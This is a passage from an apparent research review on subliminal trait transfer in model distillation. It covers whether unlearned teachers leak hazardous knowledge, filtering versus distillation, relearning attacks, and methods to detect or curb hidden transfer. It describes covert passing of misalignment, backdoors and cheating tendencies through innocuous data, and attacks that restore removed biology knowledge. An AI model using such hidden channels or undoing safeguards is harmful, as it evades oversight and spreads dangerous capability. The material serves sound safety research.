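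The students' errors support this explanation. Some students trained on text from a teacher that admired Stalin came to prefer Lenin, and some trained on text from a pro-Catholic teacher came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy. One of the post's authors suggested that the mechanism may be the same as with numbers, since in both cases many small pushes in a similar direction add up. A commenter disagreed, arguing that different models should be expected to share associations that exist in the world, but not those that exist only inside one model.

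In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) develop this idea of small pushes. They used existing data in which people had marked one of two responses as better, so the teacher wrote none of the text. The teacher selected examples that fitted a trait, such as always answering in Spanish, and a filter removed any obviously connected to it. Students from other model families then acquired the trait.

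Their theory treats a trait as a system prompt $s$ and assumes that a model's probability for a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ has a simple form:

$$\log \Pr(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r), \phi(s) \rangle.$$

Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ are vectors that represent the trait and the example, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. Most examples that seem unrelated to a trait still have a slight positive or negative correlation with it. If the selected examples are all slightly positively correlated with the trait, their combined effect can be large enough to change the student.

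For this to work between models, $\psi$ must be roughly the same in both. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, list this as an assumption of the theory. They describe earlier measurements in which the low-dimensional structure behind the formula was absent from newly initialised models and appeared during pretraining. If those measurements are right, pretrained models could share enough structure for a trait to pass between them even if their initial weights were unrelated. A newly initialised student would have to develop that structure first.

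The number experiments are harder to explain by shared meaning, because three-digit numbers have little connection to dogs. Still, models trained on similar web text may have learned some of the same faint associations between the two. Tang and colleagues' results don't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that separately trained networks develop similar internal links.

### Why fresh students can still be robust

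Tang and colleagues' results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that fresh students were robust, because the two experiments used different teachers, students and measurements.

Tang and colleagues did not suppress their teachers' preference, and with soft labels the teachers gave the word "bear" extra probability even in text about other things. Lee and colleagues' teachers, by contrast, had undergone unlearning. On Korean text, the maximum entropy teacher gave nearly uniform probabilities, so the student had little knowledge of Korean to copy. Faint traces of that knowledge might remain in the teacher's outputs on English, but nobody has shown that such traces can teach a language.

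The students also had to learn very different things. A pretrained Pythia model already has a representation of dogs and can complete a sentence about a favourite animal, so it only needs to make one completion more likely. Syla and Li interpret subliminal effects in general as strengthening tendencies that a model already had. A fresh student has no Korean to strengthen, so it would need to learn the language's words and grammar.

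Tang and colleagues came closest to testing a fresh student when they repeated the soft-label experiment on partly trained Pythia models. Students taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 in pretraining acquired almost none of the preference from teachers with much more pretraining, while students from step 4,000 acquired some of it. Teachers from step 2,000 could already pass a preference to later students, so the early students lacked the ability to learn from the signal.

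This suggests that a student needs some pretraining before it can acquire a preference in this way, but it doesn't prove that a fresh student is safe. At 2,000 steps, a Pythia model had trained on about 4 billion tokens, roughly twice as many as Lee and colleagues' students trained on in the language setting. Tang and colleagues then distilled it on at most 2.6 million tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues' students learned from their teacher throughout all 2 billion. During a distillation that long, a fresh student could develop the necessary structure and then acquire the trait.

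The two measurements would also miss different things. Lee and colleagues measured how quickly a capability returned under fine-tuning, which might not visibly change if a model's predictions shifted by one percentage point. Most of their students did not clearly match the oracle model, so a small amount of transfer may have occurred. Tang and colleagues did not attack their students, so they could have missed a student that had acquired something that makes a trait easier to learn, even though its probabilities hadn't moved.

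Several combinations remain untested. No published experiment has distilled an unlearned teacher into a separately pretrained student and then attacked the student to see how fast the knowledge returned. This matters because many developers start from a trained model, to which Lee and colleagues' result does not directly apply. In *Beyond Owls*, a random function passed through soft labels between copies of one model, but nobody has tried this between different models. It is also unknown whether a student trained from random weights on unrelated soft labels would acquire an openly expressed preference. The soft-label tests between model families used base models with at most a few billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger chat models that companies distil.

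## Can distillation free a model of hazardous knowledge?

Distillation can probably produce a model with much less hazardous knowledge than its teacher, but only if the student starts from random weights and the teacher's probabilities reveal little of that knowledge. The evidence comes from experiments on removing Korean or multiplication from small models. Nobody appears to have tested the method on hazardous biology with a student that starts from random weights. Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data has the same aim, and researchers have tested it on larger models and against much longer attacks.

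### The procedure

A developer applies unlearning to a trained model that contains hazardous knowledge, then uses that model as the teacher. Unlearning has to change the teacher's probabilities, because the student learns from them. If the teacher only refuses to answer, or the right answer drops from most likely to second most likely, soft labels can still pass the answer on. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported that safeguards on a teacher's outputs did not keep hazardous capability from students. Unlearning also has to work on every kind of text in the transfer data. A teacher that no longer answers English questions about a pathogen may still predict the next words of a German article about it.

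Suppressing the teacher too much also harms the student. In *DUET* (2026), a student that copied a teacher damaged by gradient ascent lost much of its general knowledge and did not forget the target knowledge well. A student that copied the same teacher only on the domain to be forgotten did better, but not as well as a student whose teacher was suppressed with a prompt.

The developer then chooses the transfer data. A fresh student knows nothing, so it needs a great deal of text covering everything it is supposed to learn. If the teacher's responses to hazardous text are reliably poor, that text can stay in, as the forget-domain text did in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Otherwise, leaving it out is safer, but the student then never learns to copy the poor responses the teacher does give.

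The student's starting weights matter most. An ordinary pretrained student may already hold the hazardous knowledge. Even a teacher with no knowledge of biology could then do little more than suppress it, as in the oracle-matching experiment. A student pruned from its teacher may also start with the hazardous knowledge. A pretrained student is suitable only if its own training data lacked the hazardous text, in which case filtering has already kept out most of the knowledge that distillation was meant to remove.

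Finally, the developer has to test the student with relearning attacks at several learning rates and compare it with a model that never had the knowledge. The student also has to remain useful. Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" listing what a student kept, what it lost and why the losses are acceptable. Here the developer intends the student to lose the hazardous knowledge, so the statement would need evidence that it did.

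Later training can put hazardous knowledge back into a distilled student, so the data for that training would need filtering too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the data for both the main and final phases of their models' pretraining.

### Is it data filtering by another name?

In June 2025, Fabien Roger replied to Lee and colleagues in an online discussion and questioned whether this procedure differs from data filtering, using RMU as the example. Roger had co-written an earlier study of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights.

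Roger guessed that RMU adds noise on text the model recognises as harmful and changes little else. If so, the unlearned teacher is in effect a classifier that corrupts the student's targets on harmful tokens. A developer could do the same by distilling from the original model and substituting noise wherever a separate classifier flags the text. The main advantage of unlearning would then be that one model does both jobs, which Roger thought might save half the compute. A developer might get the same saving in other ways, such as by attaching a small classifier to the teacher.

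Addie Foote replied that a teacher that has not unlearned anything also passes knowledge to its student through harmless text, as in the example of the data centre in Leeds. Foote cited the preliminary TinyStories test.

The soft-label experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová, by Mansurov and colleagues, and in *Beyond Owls* support Foote on this point, although Behrens and Zdeborová caution that their thresholds may not hold for deeper networks. The teachers in all these experiments could still fully use their knowledge, like the teacher in Roger's alternative.

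Roger thought the unlearned teacher would leak just as much wherever it fails to recognise a passage as harmful, but was only about 60% sure, and Foote disagreed. If Roger is right, both forms of distillation would leak, and a developer could avoid this only by training on filtered text without a teacher.

Bruce Lee, the study's first author, defended the method on other grounds. In the language setting, unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it. A developer can also check how an unlearned teacher behaves, and try again if necessary, before distilling it. With filtering, the developer can't see the result until pretraining ends. Lee added that harmful abilities can arise from combinations of harmless text, which are hard to identify in advance.

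Roger replied that a developer can label a small sample, train a classifier on it and let the classifier label the rest. An unlearned teacher does much the same when it generalises from a few examples to the whole corpus. The teacher's good behaviour doesn't prove that it corrupts the right training targets, so the developer would still have to check its probabilities on hazardous pretraining text, as they would check a classifier.

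Roger has the stronger argument about labels. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 documents, some of them labelled by a language model, and running it took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used for training. Lee's point about combinations is harder to answer, because a filter judges each document separately while an evaluator can test the teacher's overall ability. However, suppressing that ability in the teacher leaves the harmless pieces in the transfer data, and a capable student might recombine them.

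They also disagreed about the compute needed for UNDO's partial resets, which Roger had called "brutally expensive". Roger argued that a partial reset using half the compute of retraining saves little compared with full distillation, adds risk to an expensive run and gives less protection. Roger later conceded that a reset using about 10% of the compute of retraining could be a useful trial before a full distillation. That is perhaps its best use, since a developer could find out with little compute whether the suppression is good enough.

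Researchers could settle much of the dispute with an experiment. They would start with one trained model and one small set of labelled examples, train several fresh students of the same size, and attack them all. The forget domain should overlap with the retain domain, as medicine does with biology. Korean and English are too easy to separate. The table shows which comparisons would be informative.

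| Students to compare | What a difference in relearning speed would show |
|---|---|
| Unlearned teacher, or original teacher with noise on flagged text | Whether unlearning does more than a classifier |
| Original teacher with noise on flagged text, or with flagged text left out | Whether training on noise itself slows relearning |
| Original teacher with flagged text left out, or no teacher and the same text | How much the original teacher leaks through harmless text |

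Foote would expect the unlearned teacher's student to relearn more slowly than the student trained with a classifier, and Roger would expect little difference.

The evidence so far on whether spoiled targets help is mixed. Suppression during pretraining, which Roger had suggested, worked well for Glarou and Jaggi. O'Brien and colleagues instead mixed documents containing false biology into the training data, and found no convincing improvement over filtering. Their models often did better on the hazardous-biology questions afterwards, possibly because the documents drew attention to biological concepts that made the answers easier to guess.

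### A million tokens taught intact

An invented example shows how much might slip through. Suppose a developer distils a fresh student on a trillion tokens, of which 0.01% are hazardous. The unlearned teacher spoils the targets on 99% of the hazardous tokens and gives its original probabilities on the rest. The number of hazardous tokens taught intact is

$$10^{12} \times 0.0001 \times 0.01 = 10^{6}.$$

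A million tokens is about ten novels' worth of text. The assumed 99% may also be too high. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a classifier to find medical tokens, and it disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. If a teacher missed 11% of the hazardous tokens, the student would learn from 11 million of them.

Whether a million tokens is a lot depends on how much text it takes to restore the knowledge, and experiments give very different answers:

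| Model under attack | Test of recovery | Data the attacker used |
|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtered documents | Predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same, with RMU after pretraining | Same | 0.15 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtered tokens | Same | 0.23 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, suppression during pretraining | Same | 2.09 million tokens |
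| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, filtered documents | Questions on hazardous biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Rosati and colleagues, model pretrained on filtered data | 60% on WMDP-Bio | About 760 questions |

A million tokens is ten times what a filtered model needed to pass Glarou and Jaggi's test, but the test was fairly easy. The unfiltered model used for comparison had trained on only about 20 billion tokens, and a model can improve its predictions on medical articles partly by learning their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge more directly, but they used only one learning rate, and a stronger attack might have succeeded sooner.

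The attack by Rosati and colleagues trained the model on questions from the same benchmark used to test it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so some of the improvement may have come from learning such shortcuts. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to leakage. An attacker trains on hazardous text alone and at a well-chosen learning rate, whereas the leaked tokens would be scattered among a trillion others. The student might learn less from each leaked token because they are so scattered, or more because soft labels contain more information than text. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. They also worry that sufficiently capable models could learn dangerous skills from the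 few examples that a filter misses.

The same calculation applies to filtering. If 0.01% of O'Brien and colleagues' 550 billion training tokens had been hazardous and their filter had missed 1% of those, the models would have trained on 550,000 hazardous tokens. The filter's real miss rate is unknown, but the models still knew very little about the subject, so a leak of this size may be tolerable at that scale. The leak would grow in proportion to the transfer data, and a student trained from scratch needs far more of that data than one that starts from a trained model.

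### The evidence for filtering

O'Brien and colleagues' models were about 70 times the size of the ones Lee and colleagues made forget Korean, and the attack used almost 40 times as many tokens. Their filter first searched documents for terms associated with hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. One version removed every other document, while another used the classifier to decide which documents to keep in the final phase of pretraining.

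The filtered models did no better than chance when the test scored each possible answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Further fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models any hazardous knowledge.

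The protection is modest in absolute terms. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can train for that long can usually train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding good data would be the harder part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford improved on document filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge. The largest predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same training it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model.

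The 7,000-fold figure describes how little the model knew, not how hard it is to teach. In Rathi and Radford's own attacks, the largest model trained with token filtering needed about nine times as much medical text as the one trained with document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found only about a twofold difference in a model of one billion parameters. Small labelling errors also made token filtering much less effective, although a stricter filter, which removes more harmless text, could compensate.

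Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered hazardous-biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A distilled student that lacked the knowledge would presumably have the same weakness. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without monitors, so a developer can rely on monitors to catch such use only while the model stays on its servers. Some people argue that filtering is unnecessary because developers need monitors anyway, but this argument works only in that case.

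No study has compared filtering with distillation from an unlearned teacher at this scale. For a developer who hasn't yet trained a model, filtering is the better-supported choice, and it avoids any leakage from a teacher. Distillation makes more sense when a capable teacher already exists and the developer already planned to distil it. A developer could also combine the two by using an unlearned teacher to supply soft labels for filtered text, so that the teacher's suppression covers some of what the filter misses.

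### Is cheap removal possible?

Both approaches take roughly as much compute as training a new model. In the later personal essay, Lee argued that this may be unavoidable, because removing one capability means rebuilding structure that other capabilities use, and this should take more compute the more structure has to change. Lee said that truly sparse and fully interpretable models might be an exception.

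The evidence so far supports Lee. All nine unlearned models that Rosati and colleagues tested failed when the learning rate was high enough. Rathi and Radford found that RMU also does worse relative to filtering as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to overcome token filtering as to overcome RMU.

But repeated failure doesn't prove that something is impossible. The best combination in Xiao and colleagues' experiments withstood one well-designed attack, and researchers are still trying new methods, such as *RepSelect* (2026), which is meant to change representations more selectively. The argument is also weaker for individual facts than for broad abilities. In the June discussion, a member of Lee's own team said there is good evidence that models often store facts in specific places. Hazardous biology includes facts that might be removable for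 this reason, but also general laboratory knowledge that probably isn't.

Removal can also take little compute if the developer prepares for it before training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes a method called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. It adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it can use its general knowledge but updates only the virology neurons. The developer can later delete each group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

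In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. A conventional unlearning method only suppressed the knowledge. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out harmful tasks. So Lee's claim is plausible for broad abilities in ordinary finished models, but it doesn't extend to models designed so that knowledge can be removed.

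### What AI companies have said

Rathi and Radford say that most leading companies use at least basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. For gpt-oss, a model released with downloadable weights in August 2025, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It reused filters built for GPT-4o to find material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. This probably supplemented the filters, since half a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from.

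In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about the same four kinds of weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. The models' margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, that could mean a fall from 55% to about 45%. This is a useful reduction, but the score would still be well above chance. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

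These accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge them. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune in August 2025 that companies could certainly filter their data this way, but "who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

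O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models, when attackers can still fine-tune a model or put the missing information in its prompt. With distillation, a company could also describe its filter without disclosing whether the student also learned from a teacher trained on unfiltered text. So little has been published that outsiders cannot tell whether any company suppresses hazardous knowledge in a teacher before distilling a model for release.

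## How can hidden transfer be detected or reduced?

The most reliable test for hidden knowledge in a student is to fine-tune it on the forget domain and see whether it learns faster than a model that never had the knowledge. Newer methods can find an inherited preference even when researchers don't know in advance what it is, and others weaken the transfer during training. However, researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on preferences and similar traits, not on facts.

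### Reading a relearning curve

A low score on a hazard benchmark says little about what remains in the weights, as Rosati and colleagues' learning-rate sweep showed. A relearning curve, which plots performance on the forget domain against the amount of attack training, is more informative. The closer a student's curve is to the oracle model's, the less the student probably inherited. Lee and colleagues turn this comparison into the 0-to-1 robustness scale that they used for UNDO:

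$$\frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the forget domain after the same attack. If the unlearned model recovers to 85% accuracy, the oracle reaches 50% and the student reaches 57%, then the student's robustness is (57 − 85)/(50 − 85), or 0.8.

The result depends on how strong the attack is. Lee and colleagues' 500-step language attack used less than 1% as much Korean text as the original model's pretraining did. But they tried ten learning rates spanning a factor of a thousand, measured performance every five steps, and kept the best result each time.

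The arithmetic attack was strong enough to bring even the oracle to about 50%, so a student that ends at 50% may have inherited nothing. The early part of the curve is often more informative than the end, because with enough training every model would learn to multiply and the curves would meet.

### Testing without an oracle

Most public models have no oracle version. When Lee and colleagues tested Gemma on WMDP, they tried several kinds of attack and reported the most effective one for each model. They varied the text, the length of the passages and the learning rate, and in some attacks they slightly shrank and perturbed the weights first. RepNoise, an earlier defence, resisted other attacks but was much more vulnerable to those that altered the weights first, so using a single attack could have given a misleading ranking. The team also ran every attack on their own method, UNDO, to avoid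 choosing only attacks that worked on its rivals. The best attack found gives only a lower limit on how much knowledge remains in a model.

An evaluator can also fine-tune the model on some forget-domain facts and test it on others. This fine-tuning attack doesn't teach the tested facts, so if the model recovers them, it probably still had them. Xiao and colleagues used a version of this test, choosing attack questions that shared little information with the test questions. The main complications are that the model may work out some facts from others or simply get better at answering questions in the test's format.

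Invented facts would give a closer substitute for an oracle. A developer could train the teacher on one set of invented facts, unlearn them along with the hazardous material, and keep a second set that no model trains on. If the finished student learned both sets equally fast, knowledge of the first set probably had not reached it. This test might underestimate how much hazardous knowledge transfers, because facts added shortly before unlearning may be easier to remove than knowledge built up throughout pretraining.

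### Separating inheritance from the effects of training

A student can change during distillation for reasons unrelated to its teacher's hidden knowledge. The basic control is a second student trained on the outputs of an unmodified teacher. In the letter-counting test in *Beyond Owls*, both students had the same prompts, training settings and random seed, so the two datasets differed only in which model wrote the answers.

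*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tracked how training on a neutral teacher's data can shift a student's animal preferences. The probability of naming each animal rose and fell irregularly during training, and it fluctuated more for animals that the model already named often (a correlation of 0.83 for reasoning text and 0.87 for lists of numbers). Tests for hidden transfer should therefore compare a student both with its own starting point and with a neutral teacher's student at the same point in training.

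A placebo teacher tests whether any disturbance to the teacher would have had the same effect. In its chess experiment, *Beyond Owls* steered some teachers with random vectors instead of the vector that made a teacher cheat. Students of these placebo teachers tried to cheat slightly less often than the original model did, so steering in itself doesn't explain the cheating. For a teacher that has undergone unlearning, the matching placebo is an oracle model put through the same unlearning.

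The strongest evidence that a student inherited particular facts comes from items that only the teacher saw. The teacher memorises a random selection of items, and the student trains on none or only some of them. The evaluator then compares the student's accuracy on the rest with its accuracy on similar items that neither model saw. If the student gets 40% of the first group right and 25% of the second, the 15-point difference is what it inherited. Familiarity with the format or a general improvement would raise both scores. Behrens and Zdeborová made this comparison in their experiment with sums. Mansurov and colleagues could have done the same with GPQA by training their teacher on a random half of the questions.

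### Scanning for words that have become more likely

These controls are most useful when the evaluator knows what to look for, but a developer who distils another company's model may not know what is hidden in it.

Madl developed a scan that needs only the student and the model it started from. It flags words whose probability has risen unusually far. Ordinary training also raises some probabilities, so Madl used students without the trait to set a threshold that limits false alarms.

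Such a scan can catch a preference that transfers even when the name of the preferred thing is left out of the loss. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but Madl found that removing names isn't enough in general. When Madl left a company's name out of the loss, the student's probability for it still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average across several names. The output layer represents each word as a vector, so a student that learns to favour words with vectors similar to the missing name's also favours that name. Making the name's vector perpendicular to the vectors of those words almost eliminated the effect, while random edits of the same size did not.

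The scan is unreliable for behaviour that has no characteristic word. None of Madl's four audits detected sycophancy in either of two model families. Madl also tried to predict transfer before training by measuring the angle between the student's first update and the change in the teacher's weights. This worked very well in small digit-recognition networks but not in language models, where a low reading could be falsely reassuring.

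### Finding a direction that several students share

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the weights of several students. They reason that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, while the skills in its data vary from one task to another. The teacher generates a dataset for each of several tasks, and a separate copy of the same base model trains on each dataset. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of student $j$ gives its change, $\Delta_j$. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes, the estimated trait direction is

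$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}.$$

In effect, the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across students. Suppose three students move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the trait direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change, (1, 6), points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, so dividing gives roughly (50, 0.6), which points almost entirely towards the trait. Egan and colleagues prove that the method finds the trait if the trait is much more consistent across students than any skill and varies independently of the skills.

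They tested the method, called STIFLE, on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including lists of minerals, summaries of news articles and mathematical reasoning. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine students and removed it from the weights of the tenth. At a suitable strength, this removed the preference without harming performance on the task. (They had no measure of performance for computer code.)

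To find out what the direction represents, the researchers changed the weights along it by about five to eight times the amount needed to remove it fully. The model then mentioned the animal even when asked about something else, such as the capital of France, so an evaluator could notice this without thinking to ask about animals. However, a change this large reverses the direction that the student learned, so it is unclear why the model would keep mentioning the animal instead of avoiding it.

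The experiments used one model and low-rank fine-tuning. The teacher had the same system prompt for every task, which probably made the trait unusually consistent. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait. Egan and colleagues argue that missing an inconsistent trait matters less, because students would not show it reliably. This argument is unconvincing for a backdoor, which can be dangerous even if it rarely appears, and they have not tested the method on backdoors.

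### Recovering the teacher's prompt from its data

A developer can also look for a trait before training any student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* starts from the case in which a system prompt gave the teacher its trait. In theory, no other prompt fits the teacher's data as well on average. The task is then to find the prompt $s$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, s),$$

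where $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the teacher's reply and the model's weights stay fixed.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the method, called SALVE, approximates the search. It first replaces the prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them on the data. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it express the vectors as text. The replies are often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 16 continuations for each of the four best drafts and keeps the four drafts that make a sample of the data most probable.

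In tests on lists of numbers from Qwen teachers with four different animal preferences, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. With these prompts, the original model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teacher's real prompt and 4% with no prompt. An earlier method that also puts trained vectors into words succeeded in 7 of 20 runs. The other methods, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed the prompts, never succeeded.

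SALVE also provided useful warnings when the team diluted the lists with neutral numbers. The animal's name began to appear in the recovered prompts at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer that animal.

The search was much less reliable when a steering vector had given the teacher its preference. In about a third of those runs, it found a prompt naming the animal but rejected it because another prompt fitted the data better. In a test on human preference data selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment, its results often described the trait but sometimes included irrelevant material, such as a remark about carbohydrates. A developer who didn't already know the trait would have to judge which parts were relevant.

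### Limiting drift during training

The simplest way to limit unwanted changes is to keep the student close to its starting model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes liminal training, which adds a penalty to the usual loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities from the starting model and the student. The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

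The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with liminal training on written solutions to mathematics problems. All figures are percentage-point changes from the starting model. The trait figures are averaged over all of training because the probabilities often rose and fell.

| Model and trait | Trait, ordinary | Trait, liminal | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
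| Average of five models, animals | +3.3 | +0.9 | +23.0 | +22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, animals | +13.3 | +4.1 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, animals | +0.9 | +0.3 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, answering in French | +69.1 | 0.0 | +29.8 | +22.5 |

Gemma accounts for most of the average reduction, because little passed to the other models even in ordinary training. With lists of numbers, the average increase fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. Paraphrasing the requests often failed to prevent the transfer, and stopping training early did not prevent it. Freezing some layers helped only partly and reduced the improvement in mathematics.

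The timing of the penalty also mattered. When the team applied it only during the last pass, the Qwen student still answered in French 39% of the time on average. The French test differs somewhat from the others because the language was plainly visible in the training data. The team also tried to study misalignment but could not get it to transfer reliably, so their results don't show whether liminal training works on more dangerous traits.

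A penalty on every change may also block useful learning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, penalise movement towards one chosen trait. Before training, they measure how a prompt that induces the trait changes the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. From this they calculate a single score, $\delta$, for how far the student has since moved towards the trait. Training then minimises

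$$L + \lambda\left[\max(0,\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\tau_{\text{low}}-\delta)^2\right].$$

Liu and colleagues set the two limits from the score's normal variation, and the penalty is zero while the score stays between them. Their teacher models wrote lists of numbers, and the table gives the percentage of the student's answers that showed the trait.

| Model and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change in task accuracy (points) |
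|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| Llama, owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.3 |

Liu and colleagues found that a general KL penalty could reduce malicious answers as much as liminal training did, but only with a loss of about 12 points of task accuracy. This accuracy measures only how well the student continues lists of numbers, so the test is less informative about useful skills than the mathematics results for liminal training.

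The remaining 6.4% of malicious answers would also be too many for most uses. The score doesn't always track behaviour. In one comparison, a Gemma student's preference for tigers rose slightly while its measured drift fell.

The main limitation is that the developer has to specify the trait in advance. SALVE might help, because a prompt recovered from the data could show which trait to penalise. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

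### Is sampled text safer than soft labels?

A simpler precaution is to train the student only on the teacher's text, not its probabilities. In *Beyond Owls*, this kept the student from learning the random function, and text is also easier for a developer to filter than probabilities. But students trained on sampled text still picked up preferences, misalignment, some skill at counting letters and part of the French backdoor, so the precaution seems to weaken hidden signals without blocking them. A student may also need more text to learn the same useful material, which would expose it to more of the hidden signal.

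Sampled text is probably the safer choice for a developer who distrusts the teacher and can accept slower learning. The advantage is less clear when a fresh student learns from a teacher that has undergone unlearning, because Lee and colleagues' students were mostly robust even with full soft labels, and nobody has tested whether sampled text would make them more robust.

### Would these methods work on facts?

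STIFLE could find hidden knowledge of biology only if that knowledge changed every student's weights in much the same way, whatever the task. It seems more likely that datasets containing more biology would pass on more of the knowledge. STIFLE would then treat it as a skill and suppress it in the estimate. Much hazardous knowledge is also useful for ordinary biology, which conflicts with the assumption that the trait and the skills vary independently.

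SALVE would work only if the knowledge could fit into a prompt that the model could use. A single fact, such as the location of a data centre, might meet this condition, but a large body of laboratory knowledge would not. None of the prompts tested in *Beyond Owls* produced the random function.

Liminal training would help only if the starting model lacked the hazardous knowledge and the penalty held back that knowledge more than it held back useful learning. This was true of the animal preferences. As the team weakened a constant penalty, accuracy in mathematics improved first and the preference grew later. But a student might learn facts about dangerous and harmless pathogens together. The method also doesn't suit a student trained from scratch, which has no trained starting model to stay close to.

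Having to specify the trait is less of a problem for hazardous knowledge, since a developer can choose the subject and write questions about it. But Liu and colleagues' method would need a single score to represent thousands of facts. Penalising a student for showing knowledge on a fixed set of questions also resembles unlearning, so the student might acquire the knowledge but learn to suppress it. The developer would need to use a relearning attack to rule this out.
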